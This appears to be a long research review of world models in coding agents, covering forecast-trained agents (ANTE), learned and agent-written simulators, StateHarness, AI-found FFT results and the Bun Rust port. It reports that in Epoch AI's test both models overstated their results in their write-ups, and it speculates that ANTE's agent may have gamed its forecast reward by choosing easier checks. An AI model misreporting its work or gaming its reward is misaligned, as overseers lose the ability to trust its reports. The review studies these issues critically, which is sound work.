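With the 32B model, the full method solved 31 more of the 500 issues than the agent without forecasts, a gain of 6.2 percentage points. It also scored higher on two other sets of terminal tasks, with 42.5% against 35.6% on one and 45% against 35% on the other.

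The team repeated the evaluation three times for most of the trained agents. At 32B, the standard errors were 0.6 points without forecasts and 1.1 points with the full method, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the gap. At 7B, ANTE's standard error was 1.7 points, so the 2.8-point gain could more easily be luck.

But these repeats all tested the same trained checkpoint. Two reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can produce agents of different quality, and a standard error from one checkpoint doesn't measure that variation. The best evidence against a lucky run is that the full method did better in all four separate comparisons, three on repositories and one on terminal tasks. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about one time in sixteen. Training each 32B agent several times would show whether the full method is better, but it would be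 expensive because each run uses 128 graphics processors.

### Did the forecasts get better?

During reinforcement learning, the 32B agent's accuracy at forecasting clear check results rose from 44% to 69%. Since each forecast has only a few possible values, the obvious baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome.

Ge and colleagues don't report that score, but their imitation data allow a rough estimate. The data contain 26,751 forecasts of a pass and 15,925 of a fail, including 12,498 from submission steps, where the agent ran no check. If all of those 12,498 were forecasts of a pass, as seems likely in a collection of successful runs, then excluding them means 53% of the real checks failed. Always guessing "fail" would then have scored 53%, better than the agent did at the start. The agent could do worse than a constant guess partly because a forecast of "no clear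 result" counts as wrong when the check gives a clear result.

The final 69% is well above that estimate. But the estimate comes from stronger models' successful runs, and a weaker agent's checks probably fail more often, so always guessing "fail" would be more accurate. Guessing "fail" until the agent first edits the program and "pass" afterwards would be even harder to beat. A script written to reproduce a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it, so an agent could follow this rule without understanding the code. The same shortcut may have improved the results of the probes for program correctness discussed earlier.

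The rise may also have come from the agent learning to run more predictable checks, since it chooses which checks to run and training rewards correct forecasts. The share of steps with a scoreable forecast and the length of the runs both stayed stable, so the agent was not simply adding easy tests, but it could still have been replacing informative tests with easier ones.

Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every model on the same recorded runs, which a different model had produced. Training with ECHO reduced Qwen3-14B's average prediction error per token of terminal output from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in training, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less familiar set. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the error, although it made the agents better at the tasks. ANTE could be tested equally well by having agents from different stages of training predict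 the results of one fixed set of actions.

Another result suggests that ANTE's forecasts are informative. They were 73.2% accurate at identifying which of the 32B agent's runs had solved the task, whereas always answering "solved" would be about 57% accurate. Their Matthews correlation was 0.48, on a scale where a constant guess scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. By the end of a run, though, the agent has already seen its own test results, so these scores partly measure how well it judges finished work.

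### Did better forecasts cause better fixes?

ANTE comes closer than most software studies to the experiment this question requires, because its matched agents differ mainly in the forecasts and the training attached to them. Compared with the agent that had a memory of the past, the agent with forecasts but no step-level credit scored only 0.2 points higher at 7B and 14B (one issue in 500) and 1.8 points higher at 32B. Step-level credit added another 1.8, 2.6 and 3.0 points, respectively. So most of ANTE's advantage over the agent with a memory came from how training used the forecasts, not from writing them down. The version without step-level credit was evaluated only once, so these smaller differences are less certain.

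The simplest explanation for the gain is that the agent now foresees more of what its actions will do and chooses better ones. If so, choosing actions explicitly by their forecasts should help too. In an optional procedure called ANTE-TTO (for "test-time optimization"), whenever the agent abstains or forecasts a failure, it drafts three more actions, scores all four by their forecasts, and carries out the best. This raised the scores by 1.4 points at 7B and 2.4 at 14B, but by only 0.6 (three issues) at 32B. At 7B it used 31% more tokens than a single attempt, far fewer than four complete attempts would use.

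The scoring rule may partly explain the small gain at 32B. It gives 3 points for a forecast pass, 1 for no clear result and 0 for a forecast failure, plus 1 if the agent expects a clean run. An edit can therefore score at most 2, while a check that the agent expects to pass scores 4. A script meant to expose a bug ranks low if the agent correctly expects it to fail. In one of the paper's examples, a Django validator accepted web addresses containing line breaks. ANTE-TTO chose to run a script that the agent expected to pass. The choice was useful because that forecast was wrong, and the script's failure revealed the bug, which the agent then fixed.

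Results outside software also complicate the explanation. On eleven reasoning tests that involve no repository, the 32B ANTE agent averaged 83.3%, against 77.1% for the agent trained without forecasts. The largest difference was on a mathematics competition, where the ANTE agent scored 80.0% against 63.3%, or five more problems out of 30. The difference was only 1.8 points on predicting the output of short programs, where a better model of code should help most directly. Ge and colleagues interpret these results as foresight transferring to new domains. ANTE may instead have taught the agent a general habit of checking its work, or the other agent may have lost some general ability in training.

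The earlier projects also give mixed evidence on whether learning to predict results makes an agent better. In a test with smaller models, *CWM* reports that training on line-by-line execution raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but barely changed the SWE-bench Verified score, which went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding three million recorded agent runs then raised that score to 22.1%. Those runs contain useful actions as well as their results, so the gain may not come from learning to predict results.

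Shrivastava and colleagues isolated the effect of prediction more cleanly by taking a trained 8B agent, switching off all rewards, and continuing to train it only to predict the terminal's output. Its success rate rose by 10.0 points on a set of Python scripting tasks and by 5.2 on a broader set, but fell by 3.9 on a third. Both gains required discarding runs with malformed commands, and all three figures come from the best checkpoint on each set, which makes the method look better than it is. The results still show that learning to predict can improve an agent's actions without any signal about which actions were good. The researchers suggest that it helps most when the output directly indicates what to change next, as a Python error message often does.

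A useful control for ANTE would keep the same block and reward sizes but score the forecasts against results shuffled between steps. If most of the gain remained, it would have come from the added structure and not from accurate prediction. Counting how often each agent breaks a previously passing test would also help, since this is the failure in the date-parsing example. Ge and colleagues describe a Django patch that passed its target tests but broke logins for custom user accounts, and they found 14 more such failures in the same set of runs. They don't report whether ANTE made these failures less common.

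There is good evidence that training with scored forecasts produces better coding agents at this scale, but until someone runs these tests, the evidence that they do better because they foresee the effects of their edits will remain weaker.

### Stronger agents and slower feedback

These agents are far from the best available. ANTE scored 57.2% on *SWE-Bench Verified*, while LLM Stats' leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. ANTE's gain grew from 2.8 points at 7B to 6.2 points at 32B, but the two smaller agents are based on an older family of models, so size may not be the reason. Relative to the score without forecasts, the gain was about the same for each agent, at 11% to 12%. An agent that already resolves 95% of the issues can gain at most 5 points on this benchmark, so testing ANTE on a leading model would require harder tasks.

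Leading models may still have room to improve at the prediction itself. *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs* measured how well models predict test results, error types, memory use and running time for code from SWE-bench Verified. All the models, including frontier ones, had modest results.

ANTE is also limited to learning from results available to the harness. On the terminal tasks, the hidden tests run only once, after the agent has finished, so the forecasts cover only whether each command will exit normally and whether the task will succeed. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 still rose by 6.7 points, even though these forecasts include very little about how the program behaves.

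In the partial-refund example, the edit would run without errors and the payment system's own tests would pass. An agent that forecast both results would earn the full reward for trusting its forecast. The accounting department's automated job would write off the payments that night, after the agent had submitted its work, so the training would not count this as a wrong forecast. To learn from such failures, the agent would need to run its changes against a copy or a model of the accounting system.

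## Models of the environment kept outside the language model

With a copy of the accounting system, the refund agent could deploy its change there, run the nightly job straight away and count the payments the job writes off. It would see the damage without having to predict it. Tests, notes and simulators all put information about the environment where an agent can look it up. If they are good enough, an agent may not need a world model of its own.

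### Why an internal model might be unnecessary

The argument for this view has four steps:

1. An agent needs to predict a result only if it can't simply observe it.
2. In software it usually can, by running the code and undoing the change if the result is bad.
3. The agent can write down what it learns, and it can turn complicated rules into a program that works out their consequences.
4. Tests, notes and programs can therefore do everything that an internal model would do.

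Trial and error is enough for much everyday programming. Suppose one of twenty possible fixes works and each takes a minute to test. An agent that tries them in random order will find the right one in about ten minutes on average, without understanding any of them. But if only the nightly job reveals whether a fix worked, the same search takes about ten days, and if each wrong fix pays some customers twice, the company can't allow even the first few attempts. Expense can also rule out trial and error, since few teams could afford twenty versions of a training run like ANTE's.

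A copy of the environment solves these problems only for the parts that somebody has copied. People would think to include the accounting department's job only if they already suspected that the change might affect it. Some things are also impossible to copy. For example, a company can't raise its prices, see how many customers leave, and start again with the same customers.

Writing things down also takes understanding. Notes contain only what the agent noticed, and a simulator follows only the rules its author gave it. Even choosing a test requires some idea of what might break. The argument therefore shows that an agent can manage with a very incomplete internal model where feedback is quick and easy to get and actions can be undone. Elsewhere, the agent needs a prediction before it acts, though the prediction can come from outside the model that acts.

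### A second language model as simulator

ANTE trained the acting model to make its own forecasts, but a separate model can make them instead. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to imitate five text environments by predicting the environment's next reply from the history and the agent's latest action. For four of the environments, they recorded GPT-4o acting as the agent and kept both failed and successful runs. They collected 40,000 runs each of household tasks, simple science experiments and text adventures, and 70,000 runs in a simulated online shop. For the fifth, which consists of single calls to software tools, they used a public set of 160,000 examples.

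They measure fidelity as the share of replies that the simulator predicts exactly, including whether the task is complete. They also evaluate whole runs, using a consistency ratio. An agent attempts each task inside the simulator, and the researchers replay its actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works there directly. The ratios below are averages over seven agents.

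| Environment | Exact replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact replies, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

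A small trained model was much more accurate than a far larger one that had only been given examples. But the two scores near 99% came from ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the simulator received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. In TextWorld and WebShop, it had to infer what was hidden. The high scores therefore show that a language model can learn how a small world works when it is given the world's state, which is an easier problem than the refund agent's.

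In TextWorld, plans made in the simulator usually worked in the real game, even though only 71% of the simulator's replies were exactly right. That score was low partly because a correct reply can be worded in several ways. WebShop was harder to simulate because a simulator can't predict which products a search will return. Plans GPT-4o made in the simulator worked only 56% as often as its attempts in the real environment. The figure rose to nearly 100% when Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results.

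The simulator also needed training data with varied behaviour. In SciWorld, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which does things that GPT-4o rarely does. Training on the same number of runs from four agents raised that ratio to 0.81, but lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75. Lack of variety was also a problem for the taxi networks, since those trained on shortest paths failed after detours.

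Li and colleagues used WebShop's checkout, which ends the task, to test whether simulation helps with irreversible actions. Before paying, the agent simulated the purchase. It went ahead if the simulator predicted success and otherwise kept shopping. All seven agents did better with this check, whether the limit was 2, 4, 10 or 50 checks. With up to 4 checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 61% to 65% and GPT-5 from 51% to 54%. GPT-4-turbo rose from 18% to 33% with up to 2 checks, but only to 26% with up to 50. The researchers suggest that repeated checks lead an agent into situations that the simulator predicts less well.

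This is the most direct evidence that an external model can prevent costly mistakes, but the simulator learned to recognize bad purchases from thousands of examples. GPT-4o failed at about 70% of WebShop tasks, and these failures did no harm because WebShop isn't a real shop. A company that wants a simulator because real mistakes are expensive won't have tens of thousands of them to train it on.

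*SWE-World* (2026) also applies the idea to code repositories. It trains coding agents without Docker, the software that developers use to give each program its own working environment. A sandbox carries out simple file operations for real, and a language model predicts what commands that run code would have returned. This division is sensible because file operations are easy to carry out exactly, while setting up thousands of old projects so that their tests run takes a lot of work. But training a model on test results would not make it better at predicting business outcomes such as accounting write-offs.

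An agent may also ignore an available simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose between acting and simulating first. Many rarely simulated, even when it would have helped, and more capable models tended to simulate less. Others simulated only one possible future, or rejected the simulation's result because of their own overconfident reasoning. In the WebShop experiment the check was a fixed step before payment, which may be safer for a company than leaving the choice to the agent.

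### A program that the agent writes

The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 are a good test of whether agents benefit from writing their own simulators. An agent gets no instructions, only a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The score compares the number of actions the agent used on each completed level with a human baseline, and an agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. Experimenting in the game therefore lowers the score, but planning inside a simulator doesn't because it uses no game actions.

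The harness built by Zeng and colleagues changed several things besides making the model write each game's rules as a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, separated some of these changes. The study gave four versions of one coding agent the same 25 public games:

- The text version had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
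- The program version also had to maintain a simulator and a planner.
- The simplification version received regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
- The verification version received fixed templates and checking programs as well. Its instructions were to replay all its past actions in the simulator after every change and make each predicted grid match the recorded one, cell for cell.

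All four could write and run Python, so the text version could still use short scripts. These were the average scores:

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

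Requiring the agent to maintain a simulator made it perform worse in three of the four settings. Simplification usually helped, except in the weakest setting, where the agent may not yet have had a stable model to simplify. The verification version performed best in every setting, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version.

Each version played each game only once, so the small differences may be luck. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version scored 4.8 on one game, while the text version scored 90.6. That game alone lowered the verification version's average by about 3.4 points relative to the text version's, more than the 2.3-point gap between them in the table. In the other settings, the verification version scored between 48 and 100 on that game. Rodionov describes the failure as tunnel vision. Exact replay doesn't prevent it, because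 a simulator can reproduce everything the agent has seen and still be wrong about a move the agent has never tried.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0, against 98.8 for the verification version. It took 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and used less than a third as many weighted tokens as the verification version. Rodionov concludes that an agent using this model on the public games doesn't need a maintained simulator, simplification or replay. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games did, so its training data may have included them. Even the text version kept a written model of the environment, so the study shows that prose can be good enough for such a model, but not whether an agent could do without one.

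Scores have risen quickly on games that ARC Prize does not publish. The best verified score was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has now reached 100% when the harness preserves its earlier reasoning, and 70.3% with only its own notes. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8% in the same two conditions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with notes alone, at 81.2%.

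Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the harness for a similar gap with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. What the harness keeps for the language model clearly matters, but so does the model itself, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even with only its own notes, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's verified score from July.

A smaller model can also do well with good notes. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested hypotheses with short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, though Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together.

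### A maintained record of a project

A puzzle game has a few rules that an agent can write out in full. A large software project has too many, and most of them don't matter for a given change. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *StateHarness*, therefore had a coding agent keep a running record of only the parts relevant to its work. The agent maintains four files:

- the current problem and its best explanation so far
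- a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions
- notes on which other files, tests or documents a change may affect
- warnings about approaches that have repeatedly failed

The harness uses fixed rules to condense these files into a short brief, which it returns to the agent during the work. Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a source file, the harness searches the repository for places that might depend on it. The agent inspects each place and records whether it still needs attention. If the agent starts repeating actions without making progress, for example by rereading the same file, a fresh session of the language model can search the full log for something the agent overlooked.

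Zou and colleagues compared this harness with ordinary Claude Code on three benchmarks, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both cases. RefactorBench requires a series of structural changes to one repository. LHTB consists of long terminal tasks, of which they used five. ChainSWE presents a series of related bugs in one codebase.

| Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench: complete series finished | 29.4% | 35.3% |
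| RefactorBench: related imports, calls and documents updated | 87.0% | 95.4% |
| LHTB: average reward | 0.427 | 0.576 |
| ChainSWE: bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| ChainSWE: regressions (passing tests broken) | 16 | 23 |

The best evidence for the method is the improvement in follow-up work on RefactorBench, because the records are meant to help with updating related files. The requested changes themselves improved by only 1.3 percentage points. The gain in complete series is much less certain because it is an increase from five to six series out of 17. StateHarness also used 29% more recorded tokens on RefactorBench and 42% more on ChainSWE.

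The increase in regressions is a more serious problem. The agent fixed more bugs but also broke more things that had worked, which the programmer in the refund example wanted to avoid. On RefactorBench, the agent was no better at updating the places that call a changed function, with 93.3% correct under both harnesses. Notes of this kind can show the agent that two files are connected, but it still has to work out how a particular edit to one will affect the other.

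Sometimes notes help just by leading an agent to run the right test. In one ChainSWE example, Claude Code and the StateHarness agent both fixed a bug in sqlglot, a Python library for database queries, by changing code that many features share. Claude Code stopped once the tests for the feature in question passed, but its change had broken ten other tests. The StateHarness agent had a record that related tests used to pass, so it ran them again, found a failure and narrowed its fix. In another task, the agent noted that its compression results missed their targets and might need more work, but it finished without doing any. The agents in Vending-Bench, which run a simulated vending business, also keep notes and face the same problem of acting on them.

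### Whether an external model counts

There is a good case that an agent with an accurate simulator in its files has a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, the survey by Li and colleagues, counts a program as a world model if it predicts the next state. The proof about general agents also covers an agent that chooses well by consulting its notes, because the proof does not depend on where the agent stores its information. A company that deploys an agent also deploys its notes and programs, so it relies on their predictions too.

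The objection is that this gives the language model credit for work done elsewhere. A language model connected to a chess program could win every game, but without the program it might still try illegal moves, such as jumping a queen over a knight. The same survey describes a language model that writes a simulator as the simulator's author, not as the world model. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model's internal abilities from the tools around it and from the code it writes while working, and points out that code does not replace the model's own reasoning. An agent has to recognise that some coloured cells form a block before it can write a rule about how the block moves, and it has to notice when a note is out of date.

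An evaluation of whether an agent can run a particular project should judge the complete system, and the definition of a world model as information inside an agent or available to it suits that purpose. The evaluation should give the agent the same files, tools and history it will have at work. In a new company those files start empty, so the agent's success depends much more on whether its language model can work out what belongs in them.

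Researchers could measure the two contributions by giving a weak model a strong model's notes. If it did well, writing the notes would have been the hard part, and if it still did badly, it would be having trouble using them. Rodionov's results suggest that the language model matters more, at least in small games. GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 58.9 with only a written description, while GPT-5.4 at extra high effort scored 53.7 with the simulator, simplification prompts and replay checks.

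## New algorithms, large rewrites and open research: where software agents succeed and fail

In 2026, language models found new algorithms, and agents rewrote programs of more than half a million lines. But agents also failed at AI research projects that human researchers had already completed. All of these tasks mostly involve writing mathematics or code, so skill at writing them can't explain why some went so much better than others.

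### Fewer operations for the Fourier transform

The Fourier transform takes N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, and calculates how much of each of N frequencies the signal contains. Doing this directly requires about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, requires about N log₂ N. MRI scanners, mobile phones and audio software depend on it.

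The saving comes from reusing intermediate results, which is easiest to see in a simpler relative, the Walsh-Hadamard transform. Given four numbers a, b, c and d, it returns a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d and a − b − c + d. Calculating each output separately takes three operations, or 12 in total. A program that first calculates a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d needs only four more operations to get all four outputs, or 8 in total. Eight numbers take three rounds of eight operations, and N numbers take log N rounds of N operations.

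On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open problems, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The results included methods for computing the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers, both in slightly fewer than N log N steps. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that this broke a barrier from the 1960s. The two problems are closely related because fast multiplication treats the digits of each number as a signal, transforms both signals, multiplies the results position by position, and transforms back.

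The new multiplication algorithm arranges the values in a many-dimensional box whose side lengths are different prime numbers, as Vitalik Buterin (2026) explains in *What AI math is like*. Fifteen values, for example, fill a 3-by-5 grid. Short transforms along each side of the box combine to give the full transform. Known methods break each short transform into operations on pairs of values. The algorithm lines up these operations so that it can do many directions at once, rather than one after another as a program normally would, which turns them into Walsh transforms. It then computes a very large batch of Walsh transforms jointly, which takes slightly less work than computing them separately.

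On 24 November, OpenAI proved how far such reductions can go in linear circuits, where each gate forms a weighted sum of two values. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the Fourier transform of N samples needs at least a constant times N√(log N) gates, and that N(log N)^(½+ε) are enough for any ε above zero. For a million samples, the count could therefore fall from roughly 20 million gates to 4.5 million, ignoring constant factors.

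The new method again starts with the Walsh-Hadamard transform. It processes many inputs together and shifts their signs in a pattern, so that a fairly simple polynomial gives the exact answer at almost every position. The exceptions are known in advance, and the method corrects them separately.

### Retrieval and invention

These results refute the claim that language models can only retrieve known algorithms. David Harvey, who developed the previous record multiplication algorithm with Joris van der Hoeven, writes that mathematicians widely believed its N log N bound to be optimal. The model therefore had no faster algorithm to memorise. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) also rejects the complaint that the October gain is trivial. He argues that, for large enough numbers, it is far larger than the earlier improvements that led to N log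 N.

People have mistaken retrieval for invention before. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, the person who maintains the list of problems showed that the model had found the solutions in published papers, according to Live in the Future (2026).

Chollet's milder view, that models blend stored programs, is harder to refute, because the multiplication algorithm uses several known methods and builds directly on Harvey's own. But human mathematicians also build on known methods, and combining them to beat a bound thought to be optimal is a discovery by any ordinary standard.

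### What a checkable answer makes possible

A problem like this has no hidden state, because its definitions determine whether an answer is right. The model doesn't have to find out how a company's servers behave, for example. Most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI put the average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

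When the goal is precise, a model can also fail often without doing much harm. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a rate of about 9%, and the company counts only 63% of those results as complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports these figures and adds that 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

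The checker can be very strict. Maier describes a blogger who rebuilt the November proof on a home computer in about four hours, then changed the theorem's exponent from 1/2 to 1/3 to make it false and found that the checker rejected it. A research group can throw away nine failed proofs and publish the tenth, but a company can't do that with failed changes to a live payment system.

But a checker can only confirm that an answer meets the stated goal, which may leave out what people wanted. In *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht complains that applied mathematicians often solve the puzzles their models create and forget the original problem. The Fourier results show the difference between solving the puzzle and solving the original problem. In October the multiplication paper's exponent on the logarithm was 1 − 2⁻¹⁸². For a number with a million binary digits,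 that would save less than one part in 10⁵⁴ of the work, even if the new method had no extra overhead.

The November saving is much larger in theory, but the circuit model doesn't count data movement or memory reads, which dominate the running time of real FFT software. An engineer asked to speed up an MRI scanner would have to predict how an algorithm behaves on that scanner's hardware. The theorem was a precise substitute for that goal, and the language model could prove it without any knowledge of scanners.

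### Porting half a million lines

Bun is a toolkit for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner created it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must specify when to release memory. Bun kept crashing or leaking memory because some of its code released memory twice, too early or not at all. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically and catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

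In May 2026, Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, as *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do it.

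Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rewrite at once, and Sumner barred them from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool, while they wrote. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. After about two days, the agents had translated everything, but none of it compiled. They spent roughly another 12 hours fixing compiler errors one component at a time, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* recounts. They then worked on the remaining test failures. According to the Russian report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the complete old test suite passed on six platforms before the merge on 14 May, with no tests deleted or skipped.

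People supplied much of what the agents would otherwise have had to work out. The Zig program already settled what the Rust program should do in almost every situation. The tests contained about a million assertions, each checking one fact about the program's behaviour, and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output for problems. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the procedure that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand (quoted in Willison 2026).

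An agent porting software therefore has little need to predict the consequences of its changes. If it changes what a function does, a test can reveal the change within minutes, and the old source code shows what the function should have done. For the partial-refund request, the old code can show what must stay the same but not how the new feature should behave, because the payment system has never made a partial refund.

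Tests also miss bugs. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, criticises the quality of Bun's code before the port. According to the Chinese report *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), he also asked why, if the tests were complete enough to make a million unreviewed lines safe, they hadn't caught the memory bugs in the Zig version. This is a good question, since Bun's team found 19 regressions after the port, all of which it says it has fixed. About 4% of the new code is also in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks. But Rust's compiler checks the other 96% for a class of errors that the tests had often missed, so the port didn't rely on the tests alone.

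GitHub also rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the rebuild produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that the AI bill was about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. As with Bun, the agents started from a working product, and someone who knew it well decided what they should do next.

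### Keeping the new program working

The Bun port was merged into the main codebase after 11 days. Sumner announced a release for 7 July, but Bun 1.4 came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. From the first day of the port to the release of Bun 1.4, the project took about as long as GitHub's rebuild.

In the meantime, agents kept producing changes, evidently faster than the project could decide which ones to accept. Lockwood (2026) found in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that open proposals from Bun's main bot rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July. Shortly before the release, the project had over 5,000 open proposals in all. Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the bot made about 15,800 commits, or recorded changes, in one month, while Sumner made 790.

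The delay wasn't all spent repairing the port. The announcement, *Bun 1.4* (2026), lists over 2,900 fixed issues, many new features, and 1,517 more passing tests from Node.js, the older program that Bun is designed to replace. Willison notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had already been using the Rust version since 17 June. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) reports that by the end of October an outside company, Trigger.dev, was offering the Rust version for its customers' tasks and had moved its own code in the same containers to it.

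In October, Bun fixed another 166 issues and added a type checker, a tool that finds mismatched data in TypeScript programs. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the checker passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests and runs at least three times as fast as the official one. The checker is another port of an existing program that has a large set of tests.

So a largely agent-written codebase has survived five months of heavy change and real use since the merge. That is much better evidence about maintenance than a benchmark where the work stops after one fix. It would be stronger if Bun's team reported how many of the later bugs came from the port or the agents' own fixes, because the number of fixed issues rises whether a project is improving or repeatedly introducing new bugs. In controlled tests, the StateHarness agent fixed more bugs than ordinary Claude Code but also broke more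 passing tests, which is a reason for caution.

### Research without a known answer

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on a problem with no existing program to copy. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4.

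Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had prior knowledge of the human method. Their scores are hard to interpret because that knowledge left them much less to discover.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but those researchers rejected both results.

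Researchers who have already answered a question may be hard to please, and two questions are a very small sample. A model with a 9% success rate on the October mathematics problems would have failed both of two randomly chosen problems about 83% of the time. But the mathematicians could discard their model's failures with a proof checker, whereas in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, people who knew the subject had to use their judgement to recognise that finished, working code had not answered the question.

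### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the human time t. The curve can be written as

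p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent itself takes or how long it can run without help.

In February 2026, METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because the agent could already do most of the tasks, which left few hard enough to show where it starts to fail. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger, so the same tasks would measure their horizons even less precisely.

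A company also needs an agent that succeeds much more than half the time. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, close to the ratio in METR's early results. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about three hours. If the curve relating success rate to task length kept the same shape, 99% reliability would limit the agent to tasks of about four minutes. Little data supports the curve that far from its midpoint, but the calculation shows why a long 50% horizon doesn't make an agent safe to leave unsupervised with a payment system.

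Sumner and the agents split the Bun port into thousands of small translations, compiler errors and failing tests, most of which they could check separately. Its completion therefore doesn't imply a horizon of three person-years. An agent can complete a very large project if somebody has found a way to divide it like that. METR's tasks also have well-defined goals and automatic scoring, so the measure is less informative about research in which nobody has written down what a good answer would be.

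### Rival explanations

Differences between the models explain part of the pattern. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the mathematics, and it was probably stronger than the models in Epoch AI's main test. But a general weakness at writing code can't explain why Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2% of the human gain in that test, because a pre-release version of the same model did much of the Bun port.

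| Work | What decided success | When the agents could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | A proof | While working, without outside data | Solved |
| Bun port | Old program and its tests | Once the code compiled | Merged after 11 days |
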